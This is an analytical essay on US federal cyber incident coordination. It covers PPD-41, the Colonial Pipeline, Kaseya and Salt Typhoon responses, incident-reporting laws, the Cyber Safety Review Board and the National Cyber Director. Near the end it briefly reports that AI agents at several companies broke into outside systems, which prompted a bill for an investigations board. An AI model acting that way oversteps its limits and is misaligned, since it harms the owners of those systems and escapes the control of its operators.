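Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May 2021, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note on a computer on the company's office network. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told a House committee that the employee alerted a supervisor in the control centre, who ordered the pipeline shut down. The pipeline runs 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey and carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, according to Good Morning America. Federal agencies found no evidence that the attackers had reached the equipment that moves the fuel, so Colonial seems to have shut the pipeline down as a precaution.

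Colonial told the FBI about the attack that morning but did not call CISA, which heard about it from the FBI. The following Tuesday, Senator Rob Portman asked Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, whether Colonial would have contacted CISA if the FBI had not. Wales answered "No", according to Breaking Defense's *CISA Lacks Key Data on Colonial Hack* (2021).

This exchange became the best-known criticism of the response, but it is unfair to PPD-41 on one point. The FBI told CISA, as the directive requires, and Wales said the information came "fairly quickly", according to Utility Dive. Agencies did not share information this quickly after the 2014 attack on Sony.

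Four days into the attack, CISA still lacked the technical details it needed to warn other companies about the same ransomware. The security firm that Colonial had hired held those details and had not finished its investigation. CISA was not giving Colonial technical help either, ABC17 News reported. Wales told the senators that the wait was "not surprising" so early in an incident and that he expected the information to come, according to The Washington Times (2021). He was probably right about the usual pace. But CISA's warnings are most useful in the first days, when the same attackers may be trying the same method on another pipeline. The agency had no power to make Colonial or its contractor share the details sooner.

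The White House made the Energy Department the lead agency for the whole federal response. PPD-41 gives a sector agency a narrower job, leading the work to understand how an incident could affect its industry. The department most likely got the larger role because the urgent question by the weekend was how to get petrol to the south-eastern states, where drivers were soon queuing at filling stations. It had staff who tracked fuel stocks and it already knew the suppliers, while the FBI and CISA had no particular knowledge of how much fuel was left in North Carolina or who could bring more by road and sea.

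This choice added a fourth lead agency to the three in the directive, at least for the incident's physical effects. It also bypassed the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that screens airport passengers and was also responsible for pipeline security. Since 2018, TSA and CISA had offered to review pipeline companies' network designs, but the companies could decline. After the attack, Representative John Katko asked CISA in a letter for figures on the programme, according to Nextgov's *Federal Agencies Say ‘No Evidence’ Hackers Affected Colonial’s Operational Technology* (2021). E&E News' *Pipeline hack exposes federal holes in U.S. cyber oversight* covers the questions the attack raised about this system.

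The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether a Cyber UCG formed, and it found the criteria for forming one ambiguous and "inconsistently applied". If none formed, that is a strange omission, because the loss of nearly half the East Coast's fuel supply is a very clear example of a demonstrable effect on the economy.

The investigators did well by comparison. In June the FBI recovered around $2.3 million of the ransom of about $4.4 million that Colonial had paid. Colonial had restarted the pipeline on 12 May. The attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password.

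### Kaseya

On 2 July 2021, at the start of a holiday weekend, a Russian-speaking criminal group called REvil attacked businesses through software made by Kaseya, a Miami company. Small businesses often pay an outside firm to look after their computers, and many of those firms use Kaseya's software to do it remotely. REvil infected only 54 of Kaseya's direct clients, but through them it reached between 800 and 1,500 businesses, by Kaseya's estimate. The Swedish grocery chain Coop had to close hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working.

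The FBI had a key that could unlock the victims' files almost from the beginning, but it did not give the key to Kaseya until 21 July. According to Packet Storm's *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks*, the FBI obtained the key from REvil's servers, which it had got into after the group's earlier attack on the meat company JBS. The delay was much longer than the two extra days agents want in the hospital example above.

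Schneier's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key* quotes the Washington Post on why the FBI delayed releasing the key. The FBI was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to alert the group. Other agencies agreed to the delay, and a government assessment had found the harm less severe than officials first feared. The Post also reported analysts' estimates that immediate release could have saved victims, including schools and hospitals, millions of dollars in recovery costs.

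The operation never took place because REvil shut down its sites on 13 July. The FBI then kept the key for another eight days, for reasons that Tech Newsday's *FBI Withheld REvil Decryption Key, Victims Left Panicking* (2021) describes as unknown. By the time the key arrived, many businesses had rebuilt their systems at their own expense. Kaseya said it did not know how many of the 54 clients had been able to use the key.

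Members of both parties complained. In a letter dated 29 September, leaders of the House Oversight Committee (2021) asked the FBI to justify its decision. In *Comer Seeks Answers on FBI's Handling of Widespread Ransomware Attack*, the Office of Rep. Comer (2021) announced a request for a briefing on the three-week delay.

FBI director Christopher Wray told a Senate committee that the delay came partly from working with other agencies and allies and partly from "testing and validating" the key, MSSP Alert reported. Testing is necessary because a faulty decryption tool can ruin the files it is supposed to rescue. Wray added that the agencies had made the decision "as a group, not unilaterally". Bryan Vorndran, head of the FBI's cyber division, defended the strategy before the House committee on 16 November. He compared it to choosing a longer treatment that cures a relative's disease completely,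 even if it causes some discomfort, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Vorndran's comparison to a patient is weak because nobody asked the victims, who were harmed by the delay and did not know that anyone was making the choice. The FBI had a decent case for waiting until 13 July, since a successful operation could have spared many future victims and nobody could be sure that REvil would vanish. After REvil vanished that day, testing was the only reason left, and eight days is a long time for a hospital to go without its files. In November 2021 the Justice Department charged a Ukrainian man with the Kaseya attack, and a court later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison. Officials have not shown that the delay contributed to his prosecution.

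Kaseya is not among the four incidents in the Congressional Research Service's count, so the group Wray mentioned was apparently not a Cyber UCG. According to MeriTalk, Vorndran told the House committee little about the group's deliberations, so outsiders cannot know whether anyone argued hard for the victims.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into American telephone and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. In December 2024, White House officials thought the hacking had begun one to two years earlier. The hackers collected metadata, the records of who called whom and when, on many Americans. They used it to choose a much smaller group whose calls and messages they wanted, including members of both presidential campaigns.

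CISA saw the group first, though without realising what it had found. Its staff had noticed the hackers on federal networks and tracked them as a separate campaign under another name, CISA's director Jen Easterly said in January 2025. CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks* sets out what followed:

1. CISA's findings, together with tips from companies, gave law enforcement enough to seek court orders for servers that the hackers were renting.
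2. Copies of those servers showed the government how far the campaign extended.
3. CISA and the other agencies could then notify companies that were known or likely victims and offer technical help.

Of the five cases, this is probably the best example of the division working as Obama intended. CISA could look inside federal networks, law enforcement could obtain the servers, and CISA could take the results back to victims. The account comes from CISA's director in her last days in office, so it may be a little flattering.

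The White House was slower to bring the agencies together formally. Investigators had started work in late spring 2024, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Newspapers reported the intrusions in early October, and the Cyber UCG followed on 8 October (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Deputy secretaries set it up at a meeting so that all the agencies could follow the response, according to Nakashima's *White House forms emergency team to deal with China espionage hack*. By then the hackers had breached about 10 or 12 companies, and nobody knew how they had first got in. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the decision, but Microsoft had found some of the intrusions only in September, so the agencies may not have understood the scale much earlier.

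In December the group was meeting daily, but the hackers were still inside the networks. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said eight American companies had been hacked, and officials later raised the count to at least nine. After a briefing for senators, Rick Scott complained that there was "no accountability" and no plan to fix the problem, according to The Record's *At least 8 US telcos, dozens of countries impacted by Salt Typhoon*.

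Neuberger said the hackers would have found it far harder to get in and stay in if the companies had installed updates promptly, configured their equipment securely, watched for odd behaviour and protected administrators' accounts with a second login step. She wanted the government to require such measures, as Australia and Britain do. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's Jeff Greene said that officials had seen the hackers use existing weaknesses but no new techniques, and that each victim needed its own plan for removing the intruders. That week, CISA and the FBI advised the industry to keep logs, list the devices on the network and change default passwords, among other things.

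The agencies continued to work together after news coverage declined. In August 2025, CISA published a technical warning with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, based on investigations in several countries (CISA, 2025). The FBI's top cyber official said that year that the hackers were still in the telephone networks but dormant and "largely contained", according to CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*. In February 2026, another FBI official, Michael Machtinger, said the group was probably keeping the stolen data "in perpetuity" for later use, as reported in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026).

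### Which failures came from dividing the work?

The division led to fewer public fights between agencies than the critics of 2016 might have expected. They had worried that nobody would be in charge, yet none of the five cases includes a public fight between the FBI and CISA over who should lead. The problems the division did cause were less visible.

Officials told GAO that agencies were slow to exchange information. Agencies that keep separate files under separate rules will always lose some time sharing them. Salt Typhoon may be another example, since CISA had been following the hackers under a different name and needed outside evidence to connect the two campaigns. Making such connections is the purpose of intelligence support under PPD-41. Still, connecting campaigns is hard even within one organisation, and the laws on classified material and on evidence in criminal cases would still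 have applied if the agencies had been merged.

Kaseya is the more serious case. A single agency responsible for both investigation and repair would have faced the same choice between the victims and the operation, and it might have chosen the same way, but one official would have had to answer for both results. Wray could fairly answer the charge that the FBI had acted alone by saying that the agencies had decided as a group, but this also meant that nobody in particular owed the hospitals an explanation. Under the directive, responders are supposed to balance these interests, but there is no time limit. A rule that agents must release a key within a few days unless a senior official outside the FBI renews the delay would have been a small burden, and it would have forced somebody to reconsider the decision on 13 July.

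The government has also been unpredictable in its use of Cyber UCGs. The three known groups that dealt with intrusions all concerned foreign espionage, while the two ransomware attacks, which did more immediate damage to ordinary people, apparently had no such group. The agencies may have coordinated well enough by other means. The Energy Department's role in the Colonial response suggests that the White House prefers to appoint whoever suits the crisis rather than follow the directive's scheme. That is reasonable for the White House, but it makes it harder for a company to know in advance whom it will be dealing with.

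### Which came from poor visibility?

The government learned of four of the five incidents from companies. CISA saw the fifth, Salt Typhoon, on federal networks, where it has the right to look, but did not see it at the telephone companies, where most of the damage was. This is mainly because the law limits what each agency may do inside private networks.

Late detection gave the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds breach far more time to read federal email than any delay in coordination did. They had access to SolarWinds for about 23 months before FireEye exposed them, and the agencies then took three days to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group.

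The Colonial Pipeline incident had more to do with missing information from private companies than with the division between agencies, which is sometimes blamed. The FBI passed on what it had, but the rest belonged to Colonial and its contractor, so a single federal cyber department would have had to wait for it too. Congress at least aimed at the right problem in 2022, when it passed a law to require companies in critical industries to report cyber incidents.

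The government lacked visibility into some of its own networks as well as private ones. Some federal agencies had not kept the logs that investigators needed after SolarWinds, although the government owned those systems and could have required better logging at any time.

### Which came from weak defences?

Weak defences explain much of what happened in the Colonial and Salt Typhoon incidents. Criminals got into Colonial, which supplies fuel to the East Coast, through an old account protected only by a password. In the Salt Typhoon case, officials repeatedly recommended measures to telephone companies that any competent network manager would recognise. Machtinger said in 2026 that none of the necessary ideas were new or even very advanced, SC Media reported. The missing updates had to be installed before the attacks, so coordination afterwards could not make up for them.

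It would be wrong to blame the victims of the SolarWinds and Exchange break-ins in the way that Neuberger blamed the telephone companies. An organisation could install the compromised Orion update because it was careful about keeping its software up to date, and the Exchange attackers used flaws for which no patch yet existed. Better logs and tighter internal controls would still have limited the damage.

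Officials also have an interest in blaming companies, since it draws attention from their own conduct. CISA's record on telephone security is not good. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that a June 2022 study CISA had commissioned described "major structural vulnerabilities" in the national networks. CISA kept the study from the public for four years and resisted congressional pressure to release it. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks.

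Wyden's claim is probably too strong. One of the weaknesses in the report was an old signalling system that telephone networks use to exchange calls and messages. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used it for some early scouting but not to break in. Congress might also have read the report and not acted, as often happens. But the criticism of CISA still holds, and it has nothing to do with divided responsibility. CISA is both the lead for asset response and the sector agency for communications, so the same agency had the warning, the contacts with the companies and the duty to prepare for an incident. The federal response framework for that sector was nearly a decade old by 2025, and the Congressional Research Service found that it included tasks for organisations that no longer existed.

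CISA had no power to make telephone companies do anything. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates them, withdrew security rules in November 2025 that it had adopted after the hacks. In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would have government and industry write voluntary best practices within 18 months of its passage (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

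## Who must be told of an incident, and who reviews it afterwards?

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41, requires the Justice Department and DHS to publish contact details for victims to use. It doesn't require companies to report incidents, because it binds only federal agencies. If a hospital paid a ransom and said nothing, the lead agencies might never learn of the incident.

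Victims may keep quiet about an attack because reporting it can bring lawsuits from customers, questions from regulators and a fall in the share price. Federal help may also seem of little value to a company that has already hired a security firm. The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks persuaded lawmakers to stop relying on voluntary reporting. A later hearing in Congress opened with a reminder that the government had lacked a process for reporting ransom payments.

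### The 2022 reporting law

President Biden signed the *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022* (CIRCIA) on 15 March 2022. It applies to organisations in critical infrastructure sectors such as energy, banking and health care. Congress left CISA to decide which organisations in those sectors must report and which incidents are serious enough to report. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2022), in *Federal Legislation Requires Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Sector*, expected CISA's rule to cover large firms in finance, energy, communications, defence, and food and agriculture.

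The law sets two deadlines for these organisations:

- They must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened.
- They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was too small to require a report by itself.

CISA may not require the incident report sooner than 72 hours after the company believes an incident has occurred, so a company that has had an intruder for a year without noticing has not missed the deadline. After the first report, the company must send updates as it learns more, until it tells CISA that the incident is over. It must also preserve the relevant data, which should help with the missing evidence that officials complained about to GAO. A company that already reports much the same facts to another agency on a similar timetable can skip the report to CISA if the two agencies have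 an agreement.

PPD-41 counts an event that imminently endangers a computer system as a cyber incident, but the law excludes events that nearly cause harm. A power company that stops an intruder just in time therefore does not have to report it under the law.

Companies that report get legal protection. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report or obtain the report through a freedom of information request, and regulators generally cannot punish a company based on a report alone. The government may use reports for cybersecurity, for responding to threats to safety or serious economic threats, and for preventing child exploitation, according to a summary by the security company Rapid7 (2022). It may also use them to prosecute the attackers. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can ask for information and then issue a subpoena. CISA may pass the answers to a subpoena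 to prosecutors or regulators, so a company takes a greater risk by not reporting.

CISA must make each report available to the relevant sector agencies and other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. The president or a designee decides which agencies those are and may set a specific time limit. If the threat is continuing, CISA must immediately look for technical details it can share with others at risk without naming the victim. It must also publish findings quarterly and brief congressional leaders monthly.

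Colonial Pipeline found its ransom note early on a Friday. Under these rules, it would have had to report to CISA by early Monday, and other agencies would have seen the report by Tuesday. That is still slow if the same attackers try the same method on someone else over the weekend.

### The FBI's objection

Justice Department officials disliked the extra day and having to receive reports through another agency. On 8 November 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland urged Congress to require companies' reports to be "shared immediately with the Justice Department", according to a news story reposted on the mailing list BreachExchange. A week later Bryan Vorndran of the FBI warned the House Oversight Committee that the bureau could face serious difficulties with ransomware if the bill left it out, as FCW's *FBI wants in on cyber reporting legislation* (2021) recounts. At the same hearing he defended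 the FBI's delay in releasing the Kaseya key to victims.

The FBI wanted "real-time and unfiltered access" to whatever companies told CISA, MeriTalk reported. Vorndran thought a sentence in the bill would be enough to secure it. He said the FBI's cyber agents were spread around the country and that, with immediate access, one could be on a victim's doorstep within an hour. This is a good argument, because criminals move money and abandon rented servers quickly. When Colonial called the FBI on the first day, investigators were able to recover part of the ransom.

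The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 1 March 2022. Deputy attorney general Lisa Monaco, who had presented PPD-41 for Obama, said the bill left the FBI "on the sidelines" and made the country less safe, according to CBS News. FBI director Christopher Wray also said it made the country less safe. Emails later released by the Department of Justice show that the department and the FBI had marked up the bill by 11 February, so they seem to have gone public after failing to get their changes in private.

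The bill's supporters included officials from the other two lead agencies. Robert Silvers of DHS called reporting legislation the department's top cyber priority for the year. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged the FBI's frustration but strongly endorsed CISA's role, according to SC Media's *FBI pushes for real time cyber incident reporting mandates, liability protections*. Mark Montgomery led the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to advise on cyber policy. He called the "less safe" claim "nonsensical" because the bill did not displace existing guidance (Inside Cybersecurity's *FDD’s Montgomery*). Under the bill, companies could still phone the FBI, as Colonial had.

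Having a single recipient that does not prosecute has two main advantages. A company under attack has to make only one report, and its lawyers are more likely to let it speak frankly to CISA, whose job is to help, than to an agency that gathers evidence for trials. Lawmakers also had reason to be wary of the FBI after the Kaseya attack, which showed that the bureau would sometimes put an operation ahead of a victim's recovery.

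The argument that companies will be franker with CISA than with the FBI is weaker than it looks, because CISA has to pass the reports on and the FBI is an obvious recipient. The legal protections probably reassure a company's lawyers more than the choice of first recipient does. But Monaco and Wray were wrong that the bill would make the country less safe. Without it, most companies had no general duty to report incidents to either agency, so even a report that reached the FBI a day late was an improvement.

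Congress left the FBI's wording out of the final text, which did "not reflect any last minute changes from the FBI or others", according to an industry representative quoted in Friedman (2022), *Stakeholders praise congressional action on cyber incident reporting, CISA funding*. The White House supported the bill and said it was looking for ways to get reports to all the relevant agencies as quickly as possible, according to The Cyber Post. The 24-hour rule was the compromise, and a president who agrees with the FBI can shorten the delay without going back to Congress.

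### The delayed rule

These duties will not apply to companies until CISA issues a final rule, which it has not yet done. Its proposed rule, published on 4 April 2024, would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, according to *Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure Delayed to 2026*. Many of them told CISA that the rule included too many companies, would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, required too much sensitive information and overlapped with other regulators' rules, as Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes.

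By law, CISA had to finish the incident reporting rule by October 2025. That August, it postponed the rule to May 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026*, 2025). It then planned online public meetings for March and April 2026 to hear the objections again, but had to cancel them when DHS ran out of funding, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). CISA held the meetings in June and set a new target of September (Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, later said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

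According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, Mascellino writes, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Some regulators impose their own reporting duties on particular industries. Everyone else may report voluntarily, using a form that CISA expanded on 9 November to collect more detail about attackers' methods.

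Some of the delay is defensible. A rule that brought CISA too many trivial reports would make it harder to spot the serious ones, and banks can fairly complain about having to describe the same attack to several regulators. But more than four and a half years after Congress acted, the lead agencies depend on voluntary reports for most of what they learn about private networks, as they did at the time of the Colonial attack.

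### Voluntary sharing and the 2015 law

A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, covers voluntary sharing. Officials call it CISA 2015, but it is distinct from the agency CISA, which was created three years later. The law protects companies from legal liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with each other (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). For example, if a bank finds that attackers are using a particular internet address, it can send the address to the agency and to rival banks, which can block it, without the risk that a court will treat the exchange as collusion.

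The 2015 law never required anyone to report an incident, but the 2022 law partly relies on it. Congress borrowed several definitions from the 2015 law and told CISA to handle incident reports in a way consistent with the 2015 procedures.

Congress wrote the 2015 law to last ten years, and it expired on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses in all. The latest extension, part of a temporary funding bill passed in September 2026, runs out on 11 December 2026.

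The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support one only if Congress also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which he accuses the agency CISA of having done. The Biden administration denied it. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the law. The Trump administration's cyber officials want a plain extension, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to adopt the House text, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have to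 share information faster.

The lapses seem to have done less damage than the groups feared. Michael Daniel has an interest in seeing the law renewed, because he runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat information. Even so, he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share. He suggested renewing the law for a medium term and then updating its definitions, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

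### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The review that PPD-41 requires after each Cyber UCG can stay inside the government. In May 2021 Biden ordered DHS to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which would publish its findings. Its model was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. The first 15 members took their seats in February 2022. They were company executives and officials from agencies such as the NSA, the FBI and CISA, according to The Verge's *DHS creates Cyber Safety Review Board, targets Log4j exploit*.

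The board's charter covered "significant cyber incidents" as PPD-41 defines them. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the board had no subpoena power and relied on "voluntary cooperation". Only the president, the Secretary of Homeland Security or the director of CISA could assign it a case, so it could not choose its own.

Biden's order required the board to begin with SolarWinds. DHS instead had it review a flaw in Log4j, a free piece of software inside thousands of other products, and the board never reviewed SolarWinds. Its second review covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, many of them teenagers.

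The third review, published in April 2024, established the board's reputation. It examined how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, on Microsoft's cloud service in 2023. The hackers had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, because it was paying for more detailed logs than most customers had. The board concluded that a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft had allowed the hackers to succeed. It also found that Microsoft had published a probable explanation for the theft of the key, later realised it was wrong, and corrected it only after the board had asked repeatedly.

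That is an impressive result for a body that could not compel anyone to answer. It depended on Microsoft's willingness to take part, though, and a company with less government business might have declined. The board also had several structural weaknesses:

- CISA managed and funded it, MeriTalk notes, although CISA leads asset response and its own conduct could easily be part of an incident.
- Executives on the board could find themselves judging a customer or a competitor. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, complained to DHS that there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest".
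- The members had other jobs. The Atlantic Council's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) recommended making some of them full-time and handling conflicts through a public process.
- An article in Lawfare called the comparison with the NTSB loose. The NTSB's staff track recommendations and study trends between accidents, while the board's staff could sit idle for an unknown time, with little guidance on which incidents deserved a review.

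The failure to review SolarWinds is probably the critics' best evidence. Federal agencies had failed to notice the intruders in their own networks, and officials of the same government assigned the board's cases.

In January 2025 the board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking of telephone companies, when DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory boards, including its AI Safety and Security Board (Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). DHS gave cost as the reason. Four Democratic senators wrote to the department that the review "was effectively terminated on January 20, 2025". The case would have severely tested the board's independence, because CISA both funded the board and was the sector agency for communications. But a reformed board could have finished the review. The dismissal left the public without an independent account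 of one of the most serious espionage cases in years.

Nothing had replaced the board by late November 2026, and DHS had announced no new members. Within six days in the middle of that month, email failed at Microsoft, flights stopped nationwide, several banks had problems online and a classified network at the NSA went down. Officials tied none of these failures to hackers, but PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident does not require a hacker, so a board could have asked to review them. Instead, each organisation explained its own failure. In *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026), Paul Rosenzweig, a former DHS official, called these explanations self-serving, though perhaps accurate.

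The 2022 reporting law provides a partial substitute for the old board by requiring CISA to review any reported incident that is significant and tell others how to prevent similar ones. CISA would then be judging responses in which it had taken part, a worse conflict of interest than the old board's.

Two bills would create a proper successor. Senator Ed Markey proposed one in September 2026, after AI agents at several companies had broken into outside systems. It would create an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses as well as attacks, but it would not assign legal fault, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

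The other bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced it on 17 November. It may have the better chance of passing, but Markey's bill deals more directly with the old board's weaknesses because it would make the new board independent and give it subpoena power. Both bills are in committee, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

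## Did the National Cyber Director settle who is in charge?

In PPD-41, Obama had placed the White House cybersecurity coordinator above the lead agencies, at least as chair of their meetings in the Cyber Response Group. President Donald Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, abolished the coordinator's post in May 2018, less than two years after Obama signed the directive.

Obama had created the job of White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2009, and Michael Daniel held it when PPD-41 came out. The coordinator did not run an agency and was not confirmed by the Senate, so the job's influence came from being able to call meetings and take disputes to the president's senior advisers. Rob Joyce, on loan from the NSA, was the last coordinator.

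Bolton's staff argued that the National Security Council already had two senior directors for cyber issues and that removing a layer of management would speed up decisions. That is a fair point about a small staff, but if the FBI and DHS disagree about a hacked bank, they need a chair whom both accept, and two directors of equal rank are poorly placed to fill that role. Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser, had also left that April. DHS's plan had named the holder of his post as chair of the Cyber Response Group, so the White House had lost both possible chairs within about five weeks. It later refilled only Bossert's post.

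### From a coordinator to a director

GAO's 2020 report *Clarity of Leadership Urgently Needed to Fully Implement the National Strategy* (GAO-20-629) examined Trump's 2018 cyber strategy and the plan for carrying it out, which listed 191 activities. The National Security Council coordinated the 35 most important activities, and ten bodies led them or shared the lead. After the White House eliminated its cybersecurity coordinator position, GAO found it unclear which official was ultimately responsible for coordinating the plan and holding agencies to it. GAO suggested that Congress create a White House position by law, with enough authority to get agencies to act.

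GAO audited a strategy, so its finding does not show that any particular emergency went badly. The gap would probably have mattered more in an emergency, because an agency that misses a deadline in a plan can catch up the next quarter.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had reached much the same conclusion six months earlier. Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, chaired it, with Mark Montgomery as executive director. The commission recommended a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director in the Executive Office of the President. Bolton had shown that a White House could easily drop a post that existed only by presidential choice. A post created by law would survive a change of president or adviser. A confirmed director would also have to answer to Congress, while White House staff usually decline its invitations to testify.

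The commission also considered a new department for cybersecurity but preferred to strengthen existing agencies, especially CISA. A merger would have been slow and disruptive, as Congress knew from creating DHS out of 22 agencies in 2003. It would also have separated specialists from colleagues they need. FBI cyber agents work with the bureau's field offices and counterintelligence staff, and the Energy Department's cyber staff are useful mainly because they know the power grid.

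These are good reasons, but they led the commission to propose a director who would have almost no one under them and would have to get results from agencies that reported to other people.

In June 2020, Representative Jim Langevin, a member of the commission, introduced a bill to create the post. The Senate at first wanted only a study, but the final defence bill for fiscal 2021 created the post in section 1752. Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

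### What the law gives the director

Section 1752 makes the director the "principal advisor to the President on cybersecurity policy and strategy". The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss him or her at any time. The director's main duties are to:

- coordinate the national cyber strategy, monitor how well agencies carry it out and recommend changes to their organisation, staff and resources;
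- review agencies' annual budget proposals and advise their heads on whether the proposals fit the strategy;
- lead the government's preparation for cyberattacks "of significant consequence", including joint plans with clear lines of authority, and exercises to test them;
- consult private companies and report to Congress every year.

The director's power over agency budgets is only advisory. If the Energy Department asks for too little money to protect its networks, the director can tell the Secretary of Energy so, but the secretary can ignore the advice. Congress gave a stronger power to the head of the White House drug control office, who must certify in writing whether each agency's drug-control budget is adequate. That at least creates an embarrassing record when a budget is inadequate.

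Preparing for incidents is the director's duty closest to PPD-41, but the statute does not put the director in command. It leaves every department head's authority unchanged. The director may not direct or interfere with a criminal or national security investigation, an arrest, a search, a seizure or an operation to disrupt an attacker. The same applies to military, diplomatic and intelligence activities.

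In the hospital example, the FBI's decision to withhold the decryption keys would almost certainly count as part of an investigation or a disruption operation. The National Cyber Director could argue for the hospitals in the Cyber Response Group, but only the attorney general or the president could order the FBI to release the keys.

Congress also did not make the director chair of the Cyber Response Group, which was the old coordinator's one formal role in incidents. The coordinator had held that chair under Obama as a member of the White House staff with no legal mandate. The director, though confirmed by the Senate, would get it only if the president offered it.

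The law lets the director hire up to 75 people outside the ordinary civil service rules, and the office's size is usually given as 75. CISA had more than 3,000 employees before the 2025 cuts. A staff of 75 can write a strategy and press agencies to carry it out, but it cannot run the response to a cyber incident, and Congress didn't intend it to.

### Inglis, Coker and the National Security Council

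In January 2021, before nominating a National Cyber Director, President Joe Biden filled a rival post by making Anne Neuberger, a senior NSA official, his deputy national security adviser for cyber. She oversaw the White House's part in the SolarWinds and Exchange responses. In April, Biden nominated Chris Inglis, a former NSA deputy director and a member of the Solarium Commission, as director, and the Senate confirmed him in June. Inglis took office in July, the same month the FBI was withholding the Kaseya key. His office started with $250,000 from a White House contingency fund and had no appropriation of its own until Congress provided $21 million in November.

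Neuberger had a large advantage over Inglis because she worked for the National Security Council, which runs the committees through which disputes are escalated under PPD-41. Inglis's office was in the Executive Office of the President but outside the council. He therefore had less control over the committees' meetings than Neuberger, even though Congress had created his job to coordinate cyber policy and hers appeared in no statute.

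In practice, Neuberger and Inglis divided the work roughly by time. Neuberger's staff dealt with current incidents, foreign governments and offensive operations, while Inglis concentrated on long-term strategy, spending and the government's own networks. The division was workable, since people responding to an attack rarely have time to plan five years ahead. But it meant that a telephone company would find one White House official in charge of strategy and another in charge during an attack. Neuberger briefed reporters during the Salt Typhoon response in 2024, although the second director, Harry Coker, had been in office for most of a year by then.

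The overlap with CISA was milder, since CISA has engineers and the director's office does not, but one duty could have gone to either of them. Section 1752 tells the director to lead the coordination of federal plans for responding to serious attacks. In its 2023 plan for carrying out its own strategy, the office assigned CISA to revise the national response plan, and CISA published a draft in December 2024. The choice is easy to defend because CISA knew the subject and had the staff. But CISA leads asset response, and it was now writing rules for the FBI and ODNI as well, so an office above all three would have been a better author for the passages on who decides what. The draft also postponed the Cyber UCG's concept of operations, almost four years after Congress had told the director to see that such plans existed.

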